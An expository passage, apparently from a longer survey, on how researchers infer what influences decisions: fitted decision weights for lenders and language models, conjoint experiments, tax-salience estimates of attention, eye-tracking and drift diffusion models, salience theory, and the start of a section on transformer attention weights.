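Suppose a lender scores applicants out of 100, and her scores closely fit 20 + 0.5 × income − 2 × debt, with both amounts in thousands. An extra 4,000 of income then makes up for an extra 1,000 of debt. Income can still have more influence overall, even though debt has the larger weight. If her applicants' incomes differ by up to 60,000 and their debts by up to 5,000, income can move a score by 30 points and debt by only 10. As with cognitive salience, researchers need to put the features on a common scale before comparing their influence.

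Decision weights, like Shapley values, can be the same for two different policies. The first lender requires both a house and a guarantor, while the second accepts either. For both lenders, the weighted sum that best fits their decisions on the four possible applicants gives each feature a weight of ½. Only β₀ differs (−¼ for the first lender and +¼ for the second).

Correlated features make the weights harder to infer. If all the applicants with high incomes owned houses and nobody else did, weights of 6 and 0 on the two features would reproduce the lender's decisions just as well as weights of 3 and 3, or 0 and 6. As with the land registry and the form, only records in which the two features differ would help distinguish these possibilities.

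Weller and Barkett fitted decision weights to five language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each model judged 1,000 applicants from the German credit dataset as good or bad risks. The researchers used a regression that penalises the sum of the squared weights. This tends to spread weight across correlated features, because two weights of 3 add less to the penalty (18) than one weight of 6 (36). On a balanced set of 600 applicants, the features predicted each model's decisions well, scoring between 0.907 and 0.944 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

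The five models were right about 44% to 54% of the time, close to guessing, but they had very different policies. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%. Weller and Barkett then told the models how heavily the bank's past ratings had weighted each feature. The average share of weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, close to the share expected if a model followed the advice. But the share on being a foreign worker fell in four of the five models, although the bank's weight on it was not negligible. Accuracy figures alone would not have shown the differences in policy or these shifts in weight. The main limitation is that the applicants came from real records, in which features are correlated. Unlike people, language models can judge thousands of files without fatigue, so a researcher could also give them that many files with independently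 chosen features.

### When an average hides several strategies

Researchers who study people can also remove the correlations by making up the cases. In a *conjoint experiment*, people choose between two or more invented options, such as political candidates, whose features the researcher sets at random. Political scientists usually report how much a feature changes the chance that people choose an option, averaged over all participants and over the values of the other features. Because the features vary independently, this effect can't be due to another feature that happens to occur with it. Setting features at random also produces some strange cases, like the earlier 25-year-old with 30 years of employment.

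Averaging over people creates a different problem, because it can hide how each person decides. Suppose ten loan officers at one bank choose between pairs of applicants. In half the pairs, one applicant has both the higher income and the lower debt. In the other half, one applicant has the higher income and the other has the lower debt. Five officers look only at income and five only at debt, so an applicant with both advantages always wins, and the votes split evenly when the advantages conflict. At another bank, all ten officers weigh income and debt equally and choose at random when they conflict. At both banks, the applicant with the higher income wins 75% of the time on average, and so does the one with the lower debt. Only repeated choices by the same officer would show that nobody at the first bank balances income against debt.

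Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, looked for such differences among 3,762 American adults. Each person made 30 choices about which immigrants to admit, 30 about Senate primary candidates and 30 about climate policies. Every feature had two possible values. For each person and topic, a statistical model estimated the probability of four strategies:

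- *weighted additive*: weight all the features by importance and add them up;
- *tally*: count the features on which each option is better;
- *take the best*: choose by the most important feature on which the options differ;
- guessing.

When the two options differed on every feature, the model classified 54% of people as using take-the-best and 30% as using a weighted additive strategy. When the options shared one to three features, it classified 45% and 40% that way. The Dutch loan officers described earlier seemed far more thorough, with only 14% relying on a single indicator, perhaps because judging credit was their job. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of people in this experiment changed strategy from one topic to another, so weights fitted to someone's views on immigration may not predict much about how they would choose a senator.

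In conjoint experiments, Americans on average prefer refugees to economic migrants and skilled immigrants to unskilled ones. Banavar and Bansak's results suggest that, for the most part, some people were choosing by refugee status and others by skill, rather than each person balancing compassion against economic benefit.

Choices can't always distinguish the strategies, though. If someone gives three features weights of 4, 2 and 1 and adds them up, the first feature decides the choice because 4 is more than 2 + 1. If the options tie on the first feature, the second decides. This person reads everything but makes the same choices as someone who uses take the best and stops at the first feature that differs between the options. When Banavar and Bansak simulated people with very unequal weights like these, their model classified them as using take the best. The 54% is therefore the share of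 people whose choices *look like* take the best.

Response times give some reason to think that many people in the take-the-best group did use less information. The group chose faster than the weighted-additive group. Shared features slowed only the take-the-best group, which makes sense because a tie on the most important feature forces a person to look at the next one. This is good evidence about the groups, but it doesn't show which strategy any one person used.

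### Showing parts of a picture at random

Researchers can test which parts of a photograph influence a person's decision by varying which parts are visible. In 2001, Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns introduced a method for this called Bubbles. They covered photographs of faces except for small, soft-edged windows at random places. People then judged who the person was, whether it was a man or a woman, or whether the face had an expression. If people judge expressions correctly 90% of the time when the mouth is visible and 60% when it is hidden, the mouth influences their judgement. If showing the forehead makes no difference to their accuracy, the forehead probably has no influence.

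The same experiment can be run on a neural network, with the same masks and calculation. This is an advantage over gradients, which nobody can compute for a person. Gosselin and Schyns themselves compared people with a program that made the best possible use of the pixels.

The number of windows in the mask affects how much influence a feature appears to have. Suppose a viewer recognises a face whenever at least one eye is visible and otherwise guesses between two names. If each eye is visible with probability q, showing the left eye raises accuracy by ½ × (1 − q). That is 40 percentage points when q is 0.2, but only 5 when q is 0.9, because the right eye is usually visible anyway. A comparison between a person and a network therefore needs masks that reveal the same amount of the image. Masked images are also unnatural, and people looking through a few small windows may rely on details that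 they would ignore in an ordinary photograph.

### From influence to attention

Economists also measure influence by observing how choices respond to a feature, but many of them call the result attention. Gabaix (2017), in *Behavioral Inattention*, sets out the reasoning behind this. People start from a default value, which is whatever comes to mind without thinking, and move part of the way to the true value:

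perceived value = m × true value + (1 − m) × default value

Gabaix calls m attention. It is 0 for someone who never moves from the default and 1 for someone who perceives the true value. If a feature's true value changes a little, the person responds only m times as much as they would if they perceived the whole change, so:

m = actual response ÷ fully informed response

Suppose a shop sells 100 bottles of shampoo a week at $10 each. If the price tag includes a $1 tax, the shop sells 90. If the tag shows $10 and the tax is added at the till, it sells 96. The total price is $11 either way, so a fully informed shopper should respond equally to both. The tax at the till reduced sales by 4 bottles instead of 10, so m = 4/10 = 0.4. The shoppers acted as if the shampoo cost $10.40 when it cost $11.

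Even in Gabaix's own framework, a low m need not mean that someone made little effort. Imagine a shopper who gets only a blurred reading of a price. If she is sensible, she will compromise between the reading and the price she expected, with:

m = variance of prices ÷ (variance of prices + variance of reading errors)

If the two variances are equal, m is ½, and it would still be ½ if she had stared at the label for a minute.

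Gabaix lists five ways to measure attention and argues that only two of them measure m. One is to compare what people do with the best action, which requires a way to identify that action. In the shampoo example, the best action was inferred from the response to the tag price. Experts can also provide the benchmark. For example, health professionals are less likely than other people to pay extra for branded drugs when a generic contains the same ingredient.

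The other way to measure m uses a prediction of standard economics called Slutsky symmetry. If we compensate people for the spending power they lose when prices rise, a small increase in the price of coffee should change purchases of tea by as much as the same increase in the price of tea changes purchases of coffee. If shoppers register only half of any change in the price of coffee but all of any change in the price of tea, the first effect will be half the second. Researchers can make this comparison without knowing what anyone ought to buy. However, by itself it gives only the ratio between the two values of m, because the effects would match whether shoppers registered all of both changes or only half of both.

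The remaining methods are physical traces of attention (such as eye movements and time spent), surveys of what people know, and reminders or advice. According to Gabaix, these can show that attention is incomplete, or measure things correlated with attention, but they don't measure m. An economist who knows the interest rate may never think of it when buying a sweater, so we learn little about her purchase from a survey showing that she knows the rate. If a reminder changes nothing, people may already have been attentive, or they may have ignored it.

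This sounds as if eye-tracking were a poor substitute for the real thing, but Gabaix is using "attention" in an unusual way and says so. He calls m *effective attention* and contrasts it with *observable attention*, such as the time someone spends on a piece of information. He suggests that the two might be related by a formula like this:

m = 1 − e^(−αMT)

T is time, M is mental effort and α is a constant. T is large for a bored student who sits through an 80-minute lecture, but the student may learn almost nothing. By this formula, halving the time and doubling the effort would leave m unchanged, so we can't infer from m how long anyone looked. Psychologists who talk about selecting information for further processing mean something much closer to T and M. Gabaix's m measures influence, and the claim that it reflects attention is a hypothesis about why the influence is weak.

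### What the tax experiments found

The best-known estimates of m come from Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*. They call a tax "salient" if it is conspicuous, so that shoppers can see it in the posted price. At a supermarket in northern California, where the till added a 7.375% sales tax, they put extra tags showing the price with tax on about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants for three weeks. If shoppers had already been taking the tax into account, sales should have stayed the same.

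Sales of the tagged products fell by 2.2 units a week from a base of 29, or 7.6%, relative to other products and other stores. In these product groups, a 1% price rise reduced sales by about 1.59%, so a price rise as large as the 7.375% tax would have reduced them by 11.7% (1.59 × 7.375). The tags had 65% of that effect, which means that shoppers had been ignoring about 65% of the tax, and m was 0.35.

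That figure is imprecise. Another estimate by Chetty and colleagues put the fall in sales at 10.1%, which would make m about 0.14 by the same calculation. They also acknowledge that hundreds of new tags might have put shoppers off for reasons unrelated to tax.

Their second study avoids the problem of the tags by using changes in American beer taxes from 1970 to 2003. The posted price of beer includes excise tax, but stores add sales tax at the till. On average across their estimates, an excise tax increase that raised the price by 1% reduced beer consumption by 0.84%, while an equivalent sales tax increase reduced it by 0.03%. Sales tax also applies to many other goods, so it raises the price of beer relative to them by less than a tax on beer alone would. Adjusting for this, they raised the sales tax figure to 0.05%, which gives m = 0.05/0.84, or 0.06. The estimates again vary widely, as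 their simplest analysis gave 0.87% and 0.20%, from which m would be about 0.38 after the same adjustment. They had good reason to prefer the later analyses, since states sometimes raise sales taxes in recessions, when people buy less beer anyway.

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2018), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, ran an online shopping experiment in which 2,998 people could spend real money on household products. They measured the highest tag price each person would accept with and without tax. For example, if someone would accept a tag price of $8 without tax but only $7.80 when the till would add 80 cents in tax, the tax has a weight of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The average weight was 0.25 for people facing their normal local tax and just under 0.5 when the tax was tripled.

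An average of 0.25 could mean that everyone counts a quarter of the tax, or that a quarter of people count all of it and the rest none. The variance would be 0 in the first case and about 0.19 in the second. Gabaix cites a lower bound of 0.13 for the variance in this experiment, so the truth seems to be somewhere in between.

Gabaix collected eleven estimates of m, with an average of 0.44. Nine of them concern purchases:

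| Purchase | Less visible part | Size relative to the visible part | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Future fuel costs | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| CDs on eBay | Shipping (higher) | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| CDs on eBay | Shipping (lower) | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Household products online | Tripled sales tax | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Used car | Mileage after the first digit | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Supermarket toiletries | Sales tax | 0.07 | 0.35 |
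| Household products online | Sales tax | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Beer | Sales tax | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| iPods on eBay | Shipping | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The other two values, 0.54 and 0.41, describe how investors respond to company earnings, with the lower value for announcements made on Fridays. The average of 0.44 would have been different for another selection of products, so it is not a constant of human nature. The value of m tends to be higher when the less visible part is larger. People may be saving their effort for costs that matter, but the studies also differ in many other ways.

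### Other reasons for a weak response

Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, explains why attention is hard to infer from choices. If someone picks an orange when there was also an apple, we learn about their tastes only if they noticed the apple. Block and Marschak had made the same point in 1960, that a choice reflects both what a person perceived and what they wanted. Tax experiments remove much of this ambiguity, because a dollar of tax costs the buyer exactly as much as a dollar of price. If people respond less to the tax, it is unlikely to be because they mind losing that dollar less.

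But perception can fail in several ways. Suppose the tax is 8% and shoppers respond, on average, as if it were 4%. Half of them might ignore it, or all of them might wrongly believe that the rate is 4% and include it in every decision. They might also remember the tax on only half of their shopping trips, or be unable to work out percentages. In each case the weight m is 0.5. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones list inattention, false beliefs, rounding and forgetting among the possible causes, and define their weight to cover all of them. Chetty and colleagues also say their measure allows for any reason why people respond differently to taxes and prices.

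The supermarket study provides some evidence that shoppers didn't hold false beliefs about the tax. Chetty and colleagues surveyed 91 customers, and 75% gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point. The typical customer also knew whether seven out of eight products were taxable. Sales of untagged toiletries nearby didn't change significantly during the experiment, though they might have if the tags had taught shoppers that toiletries are taxed. Sales of the tagged products recovered once the tags came down. So most shoppers probably knew about the tax but didn't use that knowledge. They could have forgotten, found the sum difficult, or thought it wasn't worth the trouble.

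### Raising the stakes

One way to separate these explanations is to raise the tax. A higher rate should make people who skip the calculation to save effort more willing to do it, because more money is at stake, but it won't help people who can't calculate percentages. Morrison and Taubinsky (2019) modeled and tested this idea in *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities*.

Suppose a shopper thinks there is a one in four chance that a product is taxable, and working it out would take effort worth 15 cents to her. The product is taxable, and the tax is 70 cents. If she doesn't check, she allows for a quarter of the tax, 17.5 cents, and buys if the product is worth at least that much more to her than the tag price. Checking could save her from a bad purchase, but with a one in four chance of tax, it is worth the effort only if buying could leave her more than 60 cents worse off. That could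 happen only if the product were worth less than 10 cents above the tag price to her, and then she wouldn't buy it anyway. So she never checks, and the tax has a weight of 0.25 in her decision.

If the tax triples to $2.10, her quick allowance is 52.5 cents. When a product is worth $1 more to her than the tag price, buying it could leave her $1.10 worse off, so she checks, discovers the tax and doesn't buy. She now buys only products worth at least $1.50 more than the tag price, as if the tax were $1.50. The tax's weight has therefore risen to 1.50/2.10, or 0.71.

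Morrison and Taubinsky tested 1,534 people in three kinds of online store. One charged no tax, one charged the shopper's local rate and one charged triple that rate. Everyone shopped for the same three household products in each store, at prices from $4 to about $14, and some of the choices were for real money. On average, shoppers gave the tax a weight of 0.48 at the local rate and 0.79 at the triple rate.

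The weight also rose with the price of the product. At the normal tax rate, it was only 0.23 for prices of $4.60 or less. People therefore seemed to respond to the amount of tax in dollars, whether it was large because of a high rate or a high price, rather than to the strangeness of a store with triple taxes. The comparison across prices is imperfect because different people are undecided at high and low prices, but together with the comparison across tax rates, it makes a strong case that stakes matter.

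The researchers also checked whether false beliefs about the tax rate or poor arithmetic could explain the weak response. About 70% of participants knew their local rate to within half a percentage point, and their weights were 0.55 and 0.87. About 63% could work out the tax on an $8 item to within five cents, and their weights were 0.52 and 0.82. These weights are only slightly higher than those for everyone, so false beliefs and poor arithmetic can explain only a small part of the weak response. The experiment had excluded people who couldn't say which store charged which tax. Including them lowered the weights but didn't change the comparisons between stores.

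These results fit the view that many people can take the tax into account but do so only when it is worth the effort. The evidence about attention is indirect, because the researchers inferred the effort from purchases rather than observing it. They describe their model as an "as if" account of effortful thinking.

They also found that some people respond too much to the tax. Individual choices are too erratic to give each person a reliable weight, so they sorted people into groups by their choices about one product, then measured each group's average weight using their choices about the other two. The more responsive group averaged 1.04 at the normal tax rate, compared with 0.25 for the rest. From the spread of the data, they calculated that some people had a weight of at least 2.21, with a lower confidence bound of 1.55. Some people's weights also fell by at least 0.94 when the tax tripled,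 though the lower bound on that estimate is only 0.16.

A weight above 1 can be explained as the result of a shortcut, though it makes no sense as a fraction of full attention. A shopper who rounds a 7% tax up to 10% gives it a weight of 10/7, or about 1.4. If a larger tax prompts her to calculate the amount exactly, she attends to the tax more but it influences her less, because its weight falls to 1.

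## Do people look longest at what weighs most in their choice?

The tax experiments inferred attention from purchases. Eye-tracking measures attention more directly by recording where people look while they are still deciding. The equipment estimates gaze direction 50 to 1,000 times a second, and software groups the readings into fixations, the pauses between eye jumps. Researchers then draw a box around each piece of information and add up the time a person spends looking inside it, which they call *dwell time*.

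Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, found that 39% of the fixations in one of their experiments fell on neither of the two options. They also warn against treating gaze as attention. People can attend to a place they aren't looking at, or look straight at something without taking it in. Attention is a mental state, while an eye movement is an action, like reaching. If people chose snacks by reaching for them, their hands would get closer to the chosen snack just before the choice, but we wouldn't conclude that reaching had made them want it.

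Eye-trackers also don't record what people see in their peripheral vision. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, but they pick up a good deal from the edges. When experimenters hide whichever option a person isn't looking at, decisions slow down considerably, and the tendency to choose the option in view roughly doubles. When nothing is hidden, people must therefore be getting useful information about options they aren't looking at. A lender could notice a postcode in large red type without looking directly at it.

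### A model of looking and choosing

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, proposed the *attentional drift diffusion model*, which describes how looking might affect a choice between two options. Evidence builds up in a running total, V, which starts at 0. The person chooses the left option if V reaches +1 and the right option if it reaches −1. In each millisecond, V changes as follows:

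looking left: Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ + d(r_left − θ × r_right) + εₜ

looking right: Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ − d(r_right − θ × r_left) + εₜ

Here r_left and r_right are the values of the two options to the person, d sets the speed, and ε is random noise. The important number is θ, which discounts the option the person isn't looking at. If θ is 1, where the person looks makes no difference, and if θ is 0, an option counts only while the person is looking at it.

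Suppose someone values the left snack at 6 and the right one at 8, and θ is 0.3. While she looks left, V moves towards the left snack at an average rate of 6 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.6, in units of d. While she looks right, it moves towards the right snack at 8 − 0.3 × 6 = 6.2. If she divides her time equally, she will tend to choose the better snack. But if she spends 70% of her time looking at the worse one, V moves towards it at an average rate of 0.7 × 3.6 − 0.3 × 6.2 = 0.66, and she will tend to choose it.

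Rearranging the equations gives the weight of each option's value over the whole decision. If g is the share of time she spends looking at an option, then:

weight = g + (1 − g) × θ

With θ at 0.3, an option that gets 70% of the looking time has a weight of 0.79, and the other has 0.51. An option that gets 10% of the time has a weight of 0.37. So in this model, looking longer at an option always increases its weight, but the weights are more equal than the looking times.

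To test the model, Krajbich and colleagues asked 39 students to go without food for three hours and then rate 70 snacks. Each student made 100 choices between pairs of snacks and ate one of the snacks they had chosen. The researchers fitted the model to half of the choices and tested it on the other half. The best-fitting value of θ for the group was 0.3. When they fitted the model to each student separately, the average was 0.52, and 35 of the 39 had a value below 1.

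Students usually chose the snack they had looked at last, unless it was much worse than the other one. They also tended to choose the snack they had looked at for longer, even after the researchers accounted for its rating. The model reproduced both patterns well. Still, Krajbich and colleagues say that their data alone can't establish that looking affects choice, because they only observed where people looked.

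### Looking before and after the decision

Looking at a snack might make it more appealing, as the model assumes, or people might look at a snack because they already prefer it. Or something else might cause both. If a supermarket gives its most popular cereal the most shelf space, shoppers will look at that cereal more and buy it more, even if looking has no effect on what they buy.

The appearance of a display has a large effect on gaze. *The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making* (2021) combined 122 estimates of what affects where people look while making decisions. Visual factors, such as an option's position and size, mattered at least as much as cognitive factors, such as preferences. How long a person looks at something may therefore be a poor measure of how much they care about it.

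In Krajbich's experiment, people were no more likely to look first at the snack they liked more, and they looked at snacks for about the same time however much they liked them. This is some evidence against the idea that preferences simply attract the eye. But it doesn't rule out that people look at a snack because they have just decided to choose it.

Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, found good evidence that this happens. They began with a prediction of the original model. The difference between the rates at which V moves when someone looks left and when they look right is:

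d(1 − θ)(r_left + r_right)

So where a person looks should matter more when both options are valuable. With θ at 0.3, the difference it makes is four times as large for two snacks worth 8 as for two snacks worth 2. The last look should then predict the choice better when people like both snacks. But in four datasets from snack experiments, including Krajbich's original one, the link between the last look and the choice either stayed about the same or became weaker.

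Zylberberg and colleagues tested a second prediction. According to the model, people who choose the snack they rated lower probably do so because they happened to look at it for a long time. The chosen snack's lead in looking time should therefore be larger in these choices than in choices that agree with the ratings. The researchers found no significant difference in any of the datasets they tested.

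They built another model in which gaze has no effect on the decision. In this model, once the person has decided, her eyes move to the chosen snack, usually reaching it before she presses the key. This explains why people tend to choose whatever they looked at last, and why the last look doesn't become more informative when both snacks are valuable. In Krajbich's data, people became even more likely to look at the chosen snack just after pressing the key, when looking could no longer affect the choice.

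Experiments on rejection also fit this explanation. When people have to pick the option they don't want, they look more at the one they pick. If looking at an option simply made people like it, this would make them less likely to reject it. Another possible explanation is that people look for evidence relevant to the task, which here means evidence that an option is bad.

The new model doesn't explain everything. A long first look at a snack made people more likely to choose it even if they then looked at the other one, and total looking time for each snack predicted choices better than it should under the model. Zylberberg and colleagues combined the two models, but the result still wrongly predicted a larger lead in looking time when people chose against their ratings. They conclude that gaze probably reflects both the process of deciding and the decision itself. Krajbich, who helped create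 the original account, is a coauthor of this revision.

### Experiments that move people's attention

The best way to find out whether attention affects choice is to change what people attend to. Pleskac and colleagues did this with two circles of flickering dots, which they asked people to imagine as fish surfacing in two ponds. In their first experiment, a red dot flashed for 67 milliseconds on the left, on the right or in the centre before the ponds appeared. The researchers told the 61 participants to ignore the flash because it gave no information about the right answer.

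Attention can also change how things look, for example by making them seem brighter. The researchers showed the same display to two groups to separate this effect from an effect on value. The *preference* group chose a pond to fish from and earned points for the number of fish that surfaced next. The *perception* group judged which pond had more fish on average. If attention only changed what people saw, the flash should have affected both groups equally.

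The flash biased both groups towards the pond on its side, but it biased the preference group more. The researchers measured this by how many extra dots one pond needed before people were equally likely to choose either. Moving the flash from one side to the other shifted this number by 11.0 dots in the preference group and 8.0 in the perception group. For comparison, the ponds had averages of 110 to 150 dots. In a fitted version of the drift diffusion model, θ was 0.62 for preferences and 0.81 for perception.

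In the second experiment, 63 other students saw the ponds one at a time in the centre of the screen, so they didn't need to move their eyes. The researchers varied how long each pond was visible. People favoured the pond they had seen for longer. The effect was again larger for preferences, but the values of θ were closer together this time, at 0.71 and 0.76.

These experiments show that attention can affect choices, because the researchers randomized where the flash appeared and how long each pond was visible. They are weaker evidence that attention increases value. The flash's effect in the perception group was about three-quarters as large as its effect on preferences (8.0 versus 11.0 dots), so most of the effect on preferences may have come from a change in how the ponds looked. The two groups also received different feedback and payoffs, which Pleskac and colleagues acknowledge could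 explain some of the remaining difference.

Many other researchers have tried to change people's choices by changing where they look. Bhatnagar and Orquin (2022) combined these experiments in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice*. A typical manipulation moved the chance of choosing an option about 2 to 4 percentage points away from 50%. Controlling how long people looked had the largest effect, followed by where they looked last and then where they looked first. These effects are small, although a stronger manipulation might have done more. They are hard to reconcile with fits of the original model in which people ignore 70% of the value of whatever they aren't looking at. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that such fits exaggerate the effect of looking because they include looks made after the decision.

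Spending more time on an option doesn't always make it more attractive. In experiments that varied how long people considered an item, more time raised the amount they were willing to pay for items they liked and lowered it for items they disliked. Attention seems to have strengthened the reaction they already had. Similarly, an applicant with a terrible credit history wouldn't benefit if the lender spent longer looking at it.

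### Looking at features

Most of these experiments compare whole options, such as two snacks, but to explain a lender's decision we want to know about individual features, such as income and debt. *A multiattribute attentional drift diffusion model* (Fisher, 2021) extended the theory to such features. Fisher asked 34 people to make 300 choices between pairs of foods. Each pair contained one food the person liked and one they disliked, and they had to eat at least three bites of both foods in a pair they had chosen.

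Fisher's model has two discounts. While someone looks at the liked food on the left, V moves towards the left pair at this average rate:

d × [(P_left + δ × N_left) − θ × (P_right + δ × N_right)]

P is the value of a liked food and N the value of a disliked one. θ discounts the pair that the person isn't looking at, and δ discounts the kind of food that the person isn't looking at. In the best fit, θ was 0.6 and δ was 0.8. If a lender compared two applicants this way, the income she was looking at would get its full weight. The same applicant's debt would get 80%, the other applicant's income 60%, and the other applicant's debt 48%.

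The evidence for discounting features is much weaker than for discounting options. Fisher measured how well each version of the model fitted the data by its log-likelihood, where higher is better. A version with no discounts scored −29,692. Discounting only the other pair raised this by 312, while discounting only the other kind of food raised it by 1. Adding the feature discount to the option discount raised it by a further 17, which was statistically significant but small. When Fisher manipulated people's gaze in a second experiment, their choices changed as the model predicted, so looking at features seems to have some effect.

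Fisher's data also allow a rough comparison between looking and decision weights. Before making choices, people rated how much they would enjoy each pair of foods. An extra point on the disliked food's rating raised the pair's rating by 1.13 points on average, compared with 0.45 for the liked food, so the disliked food had about two and a half times as much weight. Yet people looked at it only about 35 milliseconds longer per fixation, and a fixation typically lasted a quarter to a third of a second. Someone who estimated the weights from fixation length alone would have thought that the two foods mattered about equally. The comparison is rough because total looking time also depends on the number of fixations, and because the weights come from ratings rather than choices.

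### Salience theory

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed a bolder link between attention and weight in 2012. According to their *salience theory*, large contrasts between payoffs attract attention, and people then give those payoffs too much weight. The theory therefore connects three of the meanings of salience: conspicuousness, attention and influence.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel (2022), in *Attention and salience in preference reversals*, explain how this works for a choice between two lotteries. Each possible combination of results is a *state*. If the lotteries pay x and y in a state, its salience is:

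σ(x, y) = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + 0.1)

The numerator makes large differences more salient. The denominator makes the same difference less salient when both payoffs are large, so $0 against $4 stands out more than $100 against $104. The 0.1 prevents division by zero when both lotteries pay nothing.

The decision maker then ranks the states by salience and adjusts their probabilities:

adjusted probability of state s = δᵏπₛ / (sum of the same quantity over all states)

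Here πₛ is the state's true probability, k is its rank (1 for the most salient), and δ, which is unrelated to Fisher's δ, is a number between 0 and 1. When δ is 1, the probabilities don't change.

Suppose a long shot pays $16 with a probability of 31%, and otherwise nothing. A safer bet pays $4 with a probability of 97%, and otherwise nothing. If δ is ½, each step down the ranking halves a state's weight:

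| Long shot pays | Safer bet pays | True probability | Salience | Rank | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | $0 | 0.9% | 0.99 | 1 | 2.2% |
| $0 | $4 | 66.9% | 0.98 | 2 | 79.4% |
| $16 | $4 | 30.1% | 0.60 | 3 | 17.8% |
| $0 | $0 | 2.1% | 0.00 | 4 | 0.6% |

The decision maker focuses on the possibility of getting nothing when she could have had $4. She acts as if the long shot had only a 20% chance of paying out, which makes it worth about $3.20 to her. The safer bet is worth about $3.90, so she chooses it.

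Now suppose someone shows her the bets one at a time and asks the lowest price at which she would sell each. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer assume that she compares each bet with having nothing. In the riskier bet, only the $16 win now stands out, because winning nothing is no different from not having the bet. She acts as if the chance of winning were 47% and asks for about $7.60. The price of the safer bet stays at about $3.90, so she puts a higher price on the bet she turned down.

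Psychologists and economists have known about such *preference reversals* for decades, and salience theory offers a testable explanation. It predicts that the reversals will disappear if people can see the other bet when they set their prices, because they should then make the same comparisons as when they choose.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel tested this online with 256 people and in an eye-tracking laboratory with 64. They looked at cases where someone had chosen the safer bet, and counted how often that person put a higher price on the long shot:

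| Experiment | Other bet visible | Other bet hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Eye-tracking | 62.6% | 60.5% |

Showing the other bet did not reduce reversals in either experiment. The laboratory experiment also included the $16 and $4 bets that Bordalo and colleagues had used, though here the amounts were in experimental currency. Again, showing the other bet made no significant difference to the prices.

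The eye movements help to explain why. When the other bet was there, people looked at it only about twice on average. Each look went with a fall of about 0.04 currency units in the price of the long shot, which averaged about 6.5. Salience theory predicts this direction, but two looks would lower the price by little more than 1%.

The theory also implies that people should pay most attention to the most salient state. The researchers counted how often people's eyes moved directly between the two payoffs in a state. During choices, people made an average of 0.61 such movements for the most salient state and 0.75 for the least salient, a significant difference and the opposite of what the theory implies. One likely reason is that similar numbers, such as 4 and 3, take longer to compare than numbers further apart, such as 14 and 3.

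A defender of salience theory could reasonably reply that eye movements are a poor measure of the attention the theory describes, because a large contrast may need only a glance, but this doesn't explain why the reversals continued. A better defence is that the original researchers also changed the context in another way, and found that people priced the long shot lower when they had just chosen between the two bets than when they had just answered unrelated questions. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel acknowledge that a different mechanism might explain that result.

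Other evidence is more favourable to salience theory. When Frydman and Mormann changed which payoffs of two lotteries occurred together, people's choices changed as the theory predicts. Critics attribute such results largely to *event-splitting*, the tendency to give an outcome more weight when a description divides it into several parts. The theory may still be a useful account of some choices, but the eye-tracking data provide little evidence that contrast affects weights by attracting people's gaze.

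### Features that people ignore

Economists also study the opposite problem, called *attribute non-attendance*, in which people appear to ignore a feature. It matters in choice experiments, which estimate what people would pay for features such as a food label or a cleaner river. If many participants ignore the price, a model that assumes they all considered it may greatly overestimate how much they would pay.

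Three common signs that someone ignored a feature are that they never looked at it, that it had no weight in their choices, and that they say they ignored it. These signs can easily conflict. A lender might read the postcode on every form but never let it affect her decision, so the postcode would have many fixations and a decision weight of zero. Another lender might say she ignores the postcode, because she thinks she should, even though it affects her decisions.

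In 2015, Kelvin Balcombe, Iain Fraser and Eugene McSorley used eye-tracking in a choice experiment to compare the features people said they had considered with the ones they had looked at. The two differed substantially, but both helped to model people's preferences, and each added information that the other lacked. Ellen Van Loo and colleagues found that price still affected the choices of people they had classed as visually ignoring it.

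That result is less strange than it sounds, because researchers have to decide how little looking counts as ignoring. Suppose they class a shopper as ignoring the price if she looks at it in fewer than a quarter of her choices. If she looks at it in 4 choices out of 20 and gives it full weight only in those 4, her average weight is a fifth of the full weight, not zero. She might also have seen some prices out of the corner of her eye. In either case, a model that set her price weight to zero would be wrong.

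### Differences between people and between decisions

The link between looking and weight can also depend on whether we compare different people or different decisions by the same person. A lender may usually look at the debt line for longer than her colleagues do because she cares more about debt, or because she reads slowly. On a particular form, she may look at it for longer than usual because the figure is hard to read. Researchers who mix these two kinds of variation could find a strong link among lenders and wrongly conclude that making one lender look at debt for longer would increase its weight.

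Krajbich's snack experiment contains both kinds of evidence. Students who more often looked at the left snack first also chose it more often, with a correlation of 0.38, so differences in this habit accounted for about 14% of the variation between students in how often they chose left. When the difference in ratings between the two snacks was held constant, people were also more likely to choose the left snack if they had looked at it for longer. This second comparison is closer to what an inspector needs to explain a single decision, but it includes any looks made after the person had decided.

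Pleskac's flash avoids both problems because it appeared before the ponds and its position varied randomly from decision to decision. A researcher could study the loan form in the same way by randomly varying where the debt line appears and checking that this changes how long each lender looks at it. The researcher could then test whether debt has more weight in the decisions where the line's position made the lender look at it longer.

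## Do attention weights show what a network's output depended on?

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, calculates how much information each position in a text should take from every other position it has access to. Researchers often draw these attention weights as a heat map over the words and describe the result as what the model "looked at". But a large weight, like a long fixation in an eye-tracking record, only shows where the network took information from, and that information may have made no difference to the output.

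### How a network computes attention weights

A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and revises it layer by layer. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which bring information from one position to another. A head gives the position that is reading a query vector, q, and gives each position it can read a key, k, and a value, v. The attention weight on position j is:

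αⱼ = e^(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ e^(q·kₘ/√d)

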